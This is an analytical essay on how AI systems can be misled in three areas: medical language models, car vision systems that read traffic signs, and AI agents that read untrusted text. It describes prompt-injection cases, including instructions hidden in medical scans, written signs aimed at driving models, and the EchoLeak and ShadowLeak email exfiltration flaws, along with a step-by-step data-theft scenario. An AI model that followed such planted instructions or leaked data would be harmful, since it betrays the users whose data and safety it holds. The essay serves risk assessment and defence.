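A false statement can mislead a model without any hidden instruction. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. They gave the cases to six language models and counted how often a model accepted and elaborated on the invented detail.

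The models accepted between 50% and 82% of invented details, depending on the model and the instructions. A prompt warning the models to be careful cut the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Making the models' answers less random had no significant effect. A hospital can add a warning like this at almost no cost, but a system that still accepts nearly a quarter of invented details needs somebody to check its work.

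The study doesn't measure harm, because a model can discuss an imaginary test and still recommend the right treatment. Every case in the study also contained a false detail, and real records presumably contain them much less often. If one record in 200 had a false detail, a model misled by 66% of them would be misled on about one record in 300.

Omar and Sorin took part in a larger study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, on HealthManagement.org, reports that the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports nine models and over a million prompts. The researchers asked the models to identify false medical claims, but the models accepted nearly a third of them.

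The models accepted close to half of the false claims when these were recommendations that doctors had inserted into real hospital discharge notes, but far fewer when they were rumours from social media. The formal style of the notes seems to have raised acceptance, and prompts that appealed to an authority also raised it. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, though not always. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted over 45% on average, while those above 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy may therefore get one that is easier to mislead.

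*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o also became less accurate when a question stated somebody else's opinion firmly. The paper advises users to phrase such opinions tentatively. That is sensible advice for a doctor asking for a second opinion, but a deployer can't rely on a frightened patient to follow it.

### Typing errors and tone

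Some changes to a patient's message alter a model's advice without adding false information. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, made the tone more anxious or more dramatic, or changed the patient's gender in cases where it had no medical relevance. They then asked four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

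The table gives some average results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points compared with the original messages.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice shifted towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or slangy language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not statistically clear) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9% increase in advice to stay at home. The table suggests a milder effect because part of the change went in the other direction, though the net shift was still towards less care. Errors were also about 7% more common for female than male patients after the researchers inserted extra spaces.

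These accidents may matter more than attacks because they are much more common. Suppose a clinic's chatbot reads 30,000 messages a year that contain typing errors or anxious language. If that wording causes the chatbot to wrongly send home 2% of those patients, 600 people are affected. If an attacker manipulates ten messages and succeeds 94% of the time, he misleads the chatbot about nine times. The 30,000 and the ten are invented, but in this example attacks would have to be about 60 times as common to mislead the chatbot as often.

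An attack may do more harm than an accidental error, because the attacker can choose the most dangerous advice. But accidental errors fall on particular groups. Gourabathina and colleagues chose changes that imitate patients with limited English, little experience of technology or anxiety about their health. A chatbot could do well on average and still give these patients worse care every time they write. A clinic can find this problem with an ordinary test if it sends each test message in several wordings and compares the answers. Simple slips can also introduce false facts, and *When Helpfulness Backfires* warns that models may respond with false medical information because they comply too readily with requests.

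According to MIT News, the researchers found in follow-up work, then still under review, that the same changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares clinicians and models directly, reports that both can be affected. Models reacted more than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing, but clinicians reacted more when a language model had rewritten the case, for example as a summary. Such summaries can play down or leave out clinical details, so they may mislead even doctors who would not be misled by typing errors.

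### Hidden text in scans

Some language models can also read images, and text inside an image can act as an instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound pictures and photographs of skin. They made 594 attempts to get four models to report nothing wrong. Some of the planted text was too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

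| Model | Cancers missed normally | Cancers missed with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The miss rates without an attack, shown in the middle column, are reason enough not to let these models read scans alone. The researchers chose cancers that were easy to see, and the models still missed between a sixth and two-fifths of them. All four models are now old, so the table is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

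Most attempts to repair the weakness failed. Telling a second copy of the model to look for malicious content didn't solve the problem. An instruction to behave ethically cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help the other three models. Clusmann and colleagues point out that scans often come from outside the hospital, sometimes on an unprotected disc, which gives attackers a chance to tamper with them. They still encourage hospitals to adopt these models, with better defences and people checking critical decisions.

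### What patients gain

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two, who could also see the places the system had marked.

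In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A follow-up in 2026 counted the cancers that appeared between screenings and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers.

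For 100,000 women, those detection rates mean about 640 cancers found instead of 500. To cancel the gain, an attacker would have to hide about 140 of the 640, or more than a fifth, from both the system and the radiologist who still reads every mammogram. Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. Even so, no recorded attack suggests manipulation on this scale, and a hospital that refused the system for fear of it would probably miss cancers.

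Trial evidence for language models is newer and more limited. In 2025 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported on 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had a language model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. There was no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in the result, since its model powered the tool. The design still suits a system that can be misled, because the clinician decides first and a false warning usually takes only a moment's attention.

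### Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Doctors often don't catch an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. About 80% of ratings were correct at every experience level when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

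Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not clearly help. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI scored about 14 points lower when some of a language model's advice contained deliberate errors.

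These were test cases, and doctors may take more care with real patients. Doctors may also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases when they could consult GPT-4 and 74% when they could not, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Doctors who review an AI's answers will therefore miss some errors and reject some correct answers.

If reviewers catch a share d of misled outputs, a misled output gets past them in a share p × s × (1 − d) of all uses, with p and s as in the break-even rule. Raising d from 20% to 46%, the difference between Dratsch's least and most experienced radiologists, cuts the errors that get through by about a third. That reduction is worthwhile, but no hospital should treat a reviewer's signature as proof that the reviewer would have caught an error.

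Hospitals can help radiologists catch an AI's mistakes by having them record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. But relying on AI can weaken doctors' own skills over time. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

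### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sets no maximum success rate for attacks on a device. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected devices to give reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, to plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, and to list the devices' software components. In its guidance, the FDA also asks them to describe likely attacks and submit the results of security tests.

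Draft guidance from January 2025 addresses AI more directly and lists manipulated inputs among the threats manufacturers should consider, along with corrupted training data and stolen models. Such guidance is not binding, but manufacturers who ignore it can expect questions from regulators.

Lee and colleagues complain that neither the FDA nor European regulators require robustness against attackers or "red-team" tests, in which experts try to break the system. They are right that the FDA prescribes no such test for the model itself, but their claim about Europe goes too far. The EU AI Act does mention manipulated inputs, although its duties for medical devices don't apply yet.

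A bigger gap is that the FDA never reviews many medical uses of language models. A tool that only drafts notes is generally not a medical device. US law also exempts some software that advises doctors, provided it doesn't analyse images and the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. Software that gives patients a diagnosis doesn't qualify for this exemption. But whether something is a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, and a general chatbot can answer medical questions without being sold as a medical product. A chatbot that patients consult without a doctor may therefore get no formal review, even though a system that reads scans under a radiologist's supervision does.

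### Three uses compared

| Use | Likely causes of a misled output | Who can catch it | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes | Misheard words, false details in old records | The clinician who was in the room | Some time saved |
| Second reader of scans | Altered images, unfamiliar equipment | A radiologist who sees the same scan | Large randomised trial |
| Unsupervised advice to patients | Tone, typing errors, false beliefs, planted text | Usually nobody | Weak so far |

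Drafting notes is a reasonable use if the clinician reads the draft soon after the visit, while she remembers what the patient said. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences from notes written by a language model. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. The benefit is modest. In a 2025 trial with 238 doctors in California, one of two note-drafting products cut the time spent on notes by about 10% and the other made no clear difference.

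An error in a note can also stay in the record after the visit. Models in the Lancet Digital Health study accepted false claims most often when they appeared in discharge notes, so a mistake that a busy doctor signs today may mislead the next system that reads the record. Drugs, doses and allergies should be checked separately against the prescription system, which is ordinary software that persuasive wording doesn't affect.

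The case for deployment is strongest when AI serves as a second reader of scans, even though image classifiers are easy to fool in the laboratory. The radiologist sees the original image, and faint noise that fools the classifier doesn't change what she sees. The hospital should still protect the images from tampering and check whether accuracy falls after it buys a new scanner. If it later lets the system clear low-risk scans with no human reader, the results of the MASAI trial no longer apply, because a person read every scan in that trial. The hospital would then need to run a new trial and to examine much more closely who might gain from hiding a disease.

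Unsupervised advice is the hardest use to defend at present. In a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found that language models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of invented medical cases. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. This was partly because users left out important details, and it happened without anyone attacking the system.

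The patient's alternative to the AI matters more here than in the other two uses. A misleading answer may replace good care if the patient can see a doctor tomorrow, but it may replace a guess if the nearest clinic is a day's travel away. The objections from precaution and consent are also weaker if the patient has no better source of advice and knows that nobody checks the answers.

A deployer can reduce the danger by restricting what the chatbot may say. The chatbot could be allowed to tell people to seek care but never that they don't need it, and ordinary software could block any drug on a fixed list of those unsafe in pregnancy. Under these rules, the thalidomide attack would fail even if the invented research misled the model, and an anxious or badly typed message could no longer cause the chatbot to tell a sick patient that they don't need care. However, more healthy people will go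 to the doctor. If the chatbot sends 5,000 extra people a year to a clinic that is already full, they will displace some patients who are sicker than they are.

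## Should cars rely on vision that a sticker can mislead?

Cars can reasonably rely on vision that a sticker can mislead if a map, other sensors or an attentive driver would catch the most dangerous mistakes. Driverless taxis with these cross-checks have so far had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This suggests that misread signs seldom cause crashes in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show what would happen if many people tried to fool the cars.

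### Stop signs, stickers and tape

In the most famous example, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make an image classifier mistake it for a different sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The classifier made the intended mistake in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

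In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Jiajun Lu and colleagues had doubted that such tricks would matter on the road, because an approaching car sees a sign from many distances and angles, while an altered pattern tends to work from only a few. The result from the moving vehicle weakened this argument, but Lu's group also objected that Eykholt's classifier only had to name a sign that somebody had already picked out, whereas a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's group showed that Eykholt's stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time.

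This reassurance didn't last. By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves fooled two standard detectors with both physical objects and digital images, though only by making large changes (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving.

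In 2020 the security company McAfee got a similar result with a strip of electrical tape. A Tesla misread a taped 35 mph sign as 85 mph and began to accelerate under cruise control. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely and that McAfee didn't consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* reports that the trick worked only on an older version of the Mobileye camera and failed on the latest one.

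McAfee wrote that neither Tesla nor Mobileye had said it planned to fix the cars already on the road. People keep cars for many years, so an old camera can still have a weakness a decade after manufacturers fix it in new models.

### What happened with production cars

Most research on altered signs used academic models, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced the three published methods that seemed most likely to work on an unfamiliar system, and used them to try to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had to design the stickers using two publicly available models because manufacturers keep their own models secret.

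The researchers tested 30 combinations of method, model, sign and car, driving past each altered sign three times. They did not identify the cars.

| Car | Signs it can read | Set-ups that hid the sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 2 of 12, both on the stop sign | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

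The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attackers had tried their signs on models they hadn't studied. But both set-ups that worked were on C2, and they worked on every run, which is a serious weakness in that car. An attacker who knows he is targeting a C2 could use the same stickers, even though they fail on the other three cars.

The test conditions were also narrow. The cars drove at no more than 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any single set-up, since a trick that works 63% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row.

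### How memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues think the success rate was low partly because some cars are designed to remember signs. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as a second. After the researchers hid the sign for a minute, these cars still responded to it when they drove past the spot.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool it every time it could read the sign, but needs to succeed only once to make it see a sign that isn't there. If the car has n separate chances to read the sign and the attack works with probability s each time, the chance of hiding a real sign is sⁿ, and the chance of planting a false one is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

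With five chances and s at 50%, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%. The true gap is likely to be smaller because real chances aren't independent. A pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

Memory can't explain the whole pattern in the table. C1 discarded stop-sign detections immediately, yet every attack on it failed, while the only car that was fooled had a memory. The researchers tested the production cars only with attacks that hide real signs. Their analysis implies that making a car detect a false sign is easier, so the low success rate offers little reassurance about false signs.

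### Signs that give orders

Some researchers want to use vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, to help vehicles handle unusual situations. These models can read any text in view, so a poster can act as a prompt injection.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested written signs on several experimental systems of this kind. The best attacks, which the researchers had carefully optimised, succeeded 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, a research system for driving, and 72.8% of the time on a simulated drone looking for a place to land. On a small real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked. In one example, however, a simple sign telling DriveLM to go on failed, and the system correctly stopped for pedestrians.

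The attacker also needed to know roughly what instructions the developer had given the model. Burbano and colleagues think this is realistic because such instructions often leak or appear in product documents.

A company can tell its CV-screening model to ignore every instruction in a CV, but a car can't ignore all the text it sees because it has to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows a driving model that, in edited street scenes, mistook an advertisement for a command to turn right and drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A defence that checked whether each piece of text was relevant corrected the first mistake. That is encouraging, but one example is little evidence of how reliable the defence would be over millions of miles.

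Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that they still confuse text in the scene with what the user wants, especially when giving directions or judging safety. Some of the published rates are probably too high for real roads. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes its rates as an upper bound because the researchers gave the misleading text directly to the robots' models, bypassing a camera that might have misread it.

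None of these tests involved a production car, so they don't show that cars on sale today would follow such a sign. They are still a reason not to let a vision-language model control a vehicle by itself.

### What the rest of the car can catch

A driverless car normally relies on more than a single picture of a sign. It may have several cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and a detailed map that records where the stop signs are. Its planning software also follows fixed rules, such as never driving into a solid object, however the classifier labels it.

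| Trick | What may catch it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers hide a stop sign | A map that includes the sign | The sign is new or temporary |
| Tape changes a speed limit | The map, or a maximum speed for that type of road | The false limit is plausible, such as 35 instead of 25 |
| Someone plants a false stop sign | A map with no sign there | The car has to assume that it could be real |
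| A printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera | Lidar and radar, which still detect an obstacle | The software trusts the camera over the other sensors |
| A poster gives a written order | Rules against unsafe movements | The order is legal but unwanted, such as a turn |

Extra cameras help little against a sticker, because they all see the same altered sign. Radar and lidar detect objects well but are poorly suited to reading a sign's message. A map can supply that information, but it is least useful at roadworks and accidents, where temporary signs matter most.

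Comparing several video frames is another partial check. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects over time makes a car harder to fool, but that a carefully designed attack can still succeed. Researchers have also built attacks on the other sensors, including false laser signals and specially shaped 3D-printed objects. But fooling the camera, the lidar and the map about the same object takes much more skill than fooling the camera alone with tape.

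When the sensors disagree, the car can slow down or stop. Braking unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to brake, but a car that brakes suddenly for a false sign may be hit from behind. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited this response to immobilise driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The stopped taxis blocked the street but were unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Who has to notice

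In a car with driver assistance, the driver is responsible and has to notice the system's errors. Some of the sign readers that Wang and colleagues tested may mainly display signs on the dashboard, so hiding a stop sign from them would do no harm if the driver saw it. Tape on a sign is more dangerous when the car adjusts its speed automatically. At 35 mph a car travels about 31 metres in two seconds, so a driver who is slow to react may already have passed the junction.

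A driver is more likely to notice sudden acceleration to 85 mph than a slow drift from 25 to 35 outside a school. Drivers also pay less attention after a system has worked well for months, much as the radiologists in earlier studies accepted wrong suggestions. So a manufacturer should not count on the driver to catch every plausible error.

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake. Remote staff can advise the car in confusing situations, but they can't be expected to brake in time when it misses a stop sign, so the car needs built-in checks. Driverless services can afford expensive sensors and detailed maps of a few cities, so a car with a cheap camera and an inattentive driver may be easier to exploit than a driverless taxi.

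### The crash record so far

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its *Safety Impact* compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
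| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Crashes between vehicles at intersections are the most relevant to road signs, since missing a stop sign would often cause one. Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. Waymo's number would probably be higher if its cars often misread stop signs, with or without stickers.

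Waymo did these calculations itself, but it takes the crashes from reports that US law requires and publishes the data for others to check. The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and also finds the largest reduction at intersections.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so its advantage isn't mainly due to modern vehicles.

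The comparison has several limits:

- Many human crashes go unreported, so Waymo increases the human injury rate to allow for this, using a national estimate that may not fit its cities.
- The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, careful driver would be harder to beat.
- The miles exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over this distance.

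The results also come from one company's cars, which combine cameras with radar, lidar and detailed maps. They are weak evidence about cars that rely on cameras without lidar, such as Tesla's.

Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Attackers would have to cause about one extra injury crash every 320,000 miles to cancel that benefit. Nothing in the public record suggests manipulation near this scale.

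### Waiting for better cars

Delaying driverless cars can lead to more road deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how fast the cars would spread and improve, and early release saved more lives in nearly every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

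Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars replace a tenth of all driving. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent about 400 deaths a year, so waiting ten years to release them would mean about 4,000 more deaths. Early release may also lead to better cars sooner, because developers learn from the cars' mistakes on real roads.

The argument assumes that the cars are safer once every cause of death is included. In the example, attacks that killed more than 400 people a year would reverse the result. The argument also assumes that early release doesn't delay later improvements. One horrifying attack might turn the public against driverless cars for years, even if the cars had saved many more people than the attack killed.

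Critics worry most about a flaw that every car in a fleet shares. Waymo's cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, but a single attack that caused 55 such crashes in one day would erase that gain, and an average over past miles can't rule out such an attack.

The worry about altered signs is weaker than it first seems, because a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. An attacker who wants 55 crashes at different junctions has to visit many of them. Copycats could find the design online and use it in other cities, but after the first few incidents the operator would have time to add the real signs to its map or take the cars off the road. The objection applies much better to someone who breaks into the company's computers and sends the whole fleet a malicious update, which making the vision harder to fool would not prevent.

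Privately owned cars are harder to protect. If the weakness is in an old camera, the manufacturer may be unable or unwilling to fix it and can't easily order owners to stop driving.

### Why not just steal the sign?

Nicholas Frosst points out that a saboteur can take down a stop sign, which is a good reason to doubt that many will bother with stickers. Removing a sign can kill people. In 1996 a truck killed three young men in Florida after they drove through a junction where the stop sign was down. Road safety has always depended on most people not wanting to remove signs and on the law punishing people who remove them.

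The comparison with removing a sign works best for a sticker that hides one. Both attacks require someone to go to the junction, affect only that junction, and are crimes. A driverless car with a good map may even cope better with a missing sign than a human driver who doesn't know the area.

The comparison with a missing sign works less well in other respects. Drivers soon notice and report a missing sign, but a sign with a few odd stickers still looks fine to them and may stay up for weeks. A missing sign endangers everyone, while an altered one can target a single make of car, which might appeal to someone with a grudge against its manufacturer. And if vision-language models were in control, a poster might direct a car somewhere, which a missing sign can't do.

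### What the rules require

United Nations Regulation 155, which the EU and many other countries apply, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles. A manufacturer has to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, test the protections, and watch for attacks after sale. But the regulation sets no minimum performance for reading altered signs, and it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a public sign doesn't threaten any component of the car. The EU AI Act doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves cars to separate vehicle laws and its Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

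The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mentioned altered road signs in its nonbinding 2022 cybersecurity guidance as something manufacturers should consider. The country also has no performance standards yet for driverless cars. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, from July 2026, announces a three-year, $5 million project to help develop such standards, but doesn't mention cybersecurity or manipulated signs.

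For now, US regulators rely mainly on finding problems after release. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. Before this requirement, NHTSA heard about such crashes haphazardly, for instance from the media or the police, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, faces closer supervision. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted it from some vehicle standards and allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times and send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can also order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

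The power to stop the fleet is a sensible response to a flaw that all the cars share, and the monthly reports could reveal cars that run stop signs without crashing. But neither lets the regulator know in advance how easily the cars can be fooled. A draft law for commercial vehicles, the BUILD 250 Act, would require manufacturers to include a cybersecurity plan in their evidence that a vehicle is as safe as one with a human driver. Regulators could ask for more specific evidence, such as a closed-track test with altered, missing and false signs at normal driving speeds, and a public report of what the whole car did.

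## Should AI agents that read untrusted text get access to private data?

AI agents that read untrusted text should usually get access to private data only if something other than the model limits what they can do with the data. An agent that reads text from strangers, sees private data and can send messages without approval gives an attacker everything needed to steal that data, and even the most resistant models still follow some planted instructions. Many agents remain useful with only two of these abilities, or with a person approving the few actions that could do serious harm.

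### How a planted instruction uses the agent's permissions

An attacker who fools an email agent doesn't need the user's password, because the agent is already logged in. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an agent that forwards its user's tax documents to a stranger. The theft would happen in these steps:

1. A user connects an agent to her email account, which also contains her tax documents.
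2. The attacker sends her an email containing an instruction meant for the agent.
3. She asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of her unread messages.
4. The agent fetches the messages, and the model receives the attacker's text in the same stream as her request.
5. The model treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task and tells the email program to send him the documents.
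6. The email program confirms that the command comes from her account and sends them.

The password and the email program work as intended, but they can't stop the theft, because she authorised the agent to read and send email and the program can't detect whether she wanted a message sent. Training the model to resist injection makes step 5 less likely. A deployer can also prevent the theft without improving the model, by denying the agent access to the documents, blocking it from reading strangers' emails, or requiring approval before it sends anything.

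Browser agents also weaken the protection that stops one website from reading another's data. Browsers have had it since 1995, and it keeps a suspicious page in one tab from seeing a bank balance in the next. An agent that works across several tabs has to read them all, as the Hungarian news site Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026) explains. Someone who puts an instruction on the suspicious page may therefore be able to reach the bank's data through the agent.

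### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. In 2025 the firm Aim Security showed that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak what it found, a flaw called EchoLeak.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine material and follow the email's instructions. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot then looked up other data and encoded it in a web request the attacker could observe, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Anything Copilot could look up for that employee was potentially exposed.

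Aim reported the flaw privately, and the details became public in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Those scores reflect how easy and damaging an attack would be, but not how many people would attempt one.

The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack it describes the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product customers were using. By Raff and colleagues' stricter definition, the attack would be only a reported weakness with no confirmed misuse.

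Microsoft's statement is somewhat reassuring, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own logs. Customers might have struggled to find an attack themselves. A similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, let a hidden instruction in an email make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it out from OpenAI's servers. The leak might leave no trace on the user's computer or in her employer's monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

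EchoLeak also shows that a deployer can easily overlook a way for data to get out. Copilot could leak data without permission to send email, because a web request made while producing an answer was enough. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that let an attacker hide private data in a link, but the data leaked only if the user clicked. Staff who had learned not to click on odd links would have had some protection against that flaw, but none against EchoLeak.

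### The decision to release Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 without claiming to have solved prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported the safeguards that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, described at the launch. In "logged out mode" the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and "Watch Mode" helps the user stay in control while the agent is on a sensitive site. OpenAI had also built systems to detect and block attacks quickly. Users soon posted successful attacks, including one in which a web page secretly changed the user's clipboard.

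OpenAI argued in December that the agent can do much of a person's everyday work because it uses the same browser and accounts, and that constant testing can keep reducing the risk. OpenAI admitted that a successful attack might do almost anything the user could, including sending money and deleting files. It advised users to stay logged out when a task didn't need an account, to check every request for confirmation, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their emails and do whatever was needed.

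The advice is sensible, but it rules out much of what makes the product attractive. OpenAI says it wants people to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague who understands security, and people let such colleagues handle their email. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the December update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

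In the same month, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists planted instructions and phishing sites that steal passwords among Gartner's reasons. Other reasons don't involve an attacker, such as expensive purchases made by mistake and employees having the browser complete their security training.

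Gartner's advice to block AI browsers made sense for most companies. Their employees had worked without these browsers until very recently, and much of the data at risk belonged to customers who had never agreed to that risk. The advice is less convincing for someone who uses a logged-out agent to compare hotel prices. The word "adequately" also makes it unclear when a company could lift the block.

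Researchers kept finding ways to misuse these browsers in 2026:

- In June the security firm LayerX tricked several of them, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into leaking login details, as Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported.
- In July a University of Washington study found serious risks in four of seven: Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini, and Claude for Chrome. Origo reports that OpenAI and Perplexity objected that the researchers hadn't demonstrated a complete attack from start to finish.
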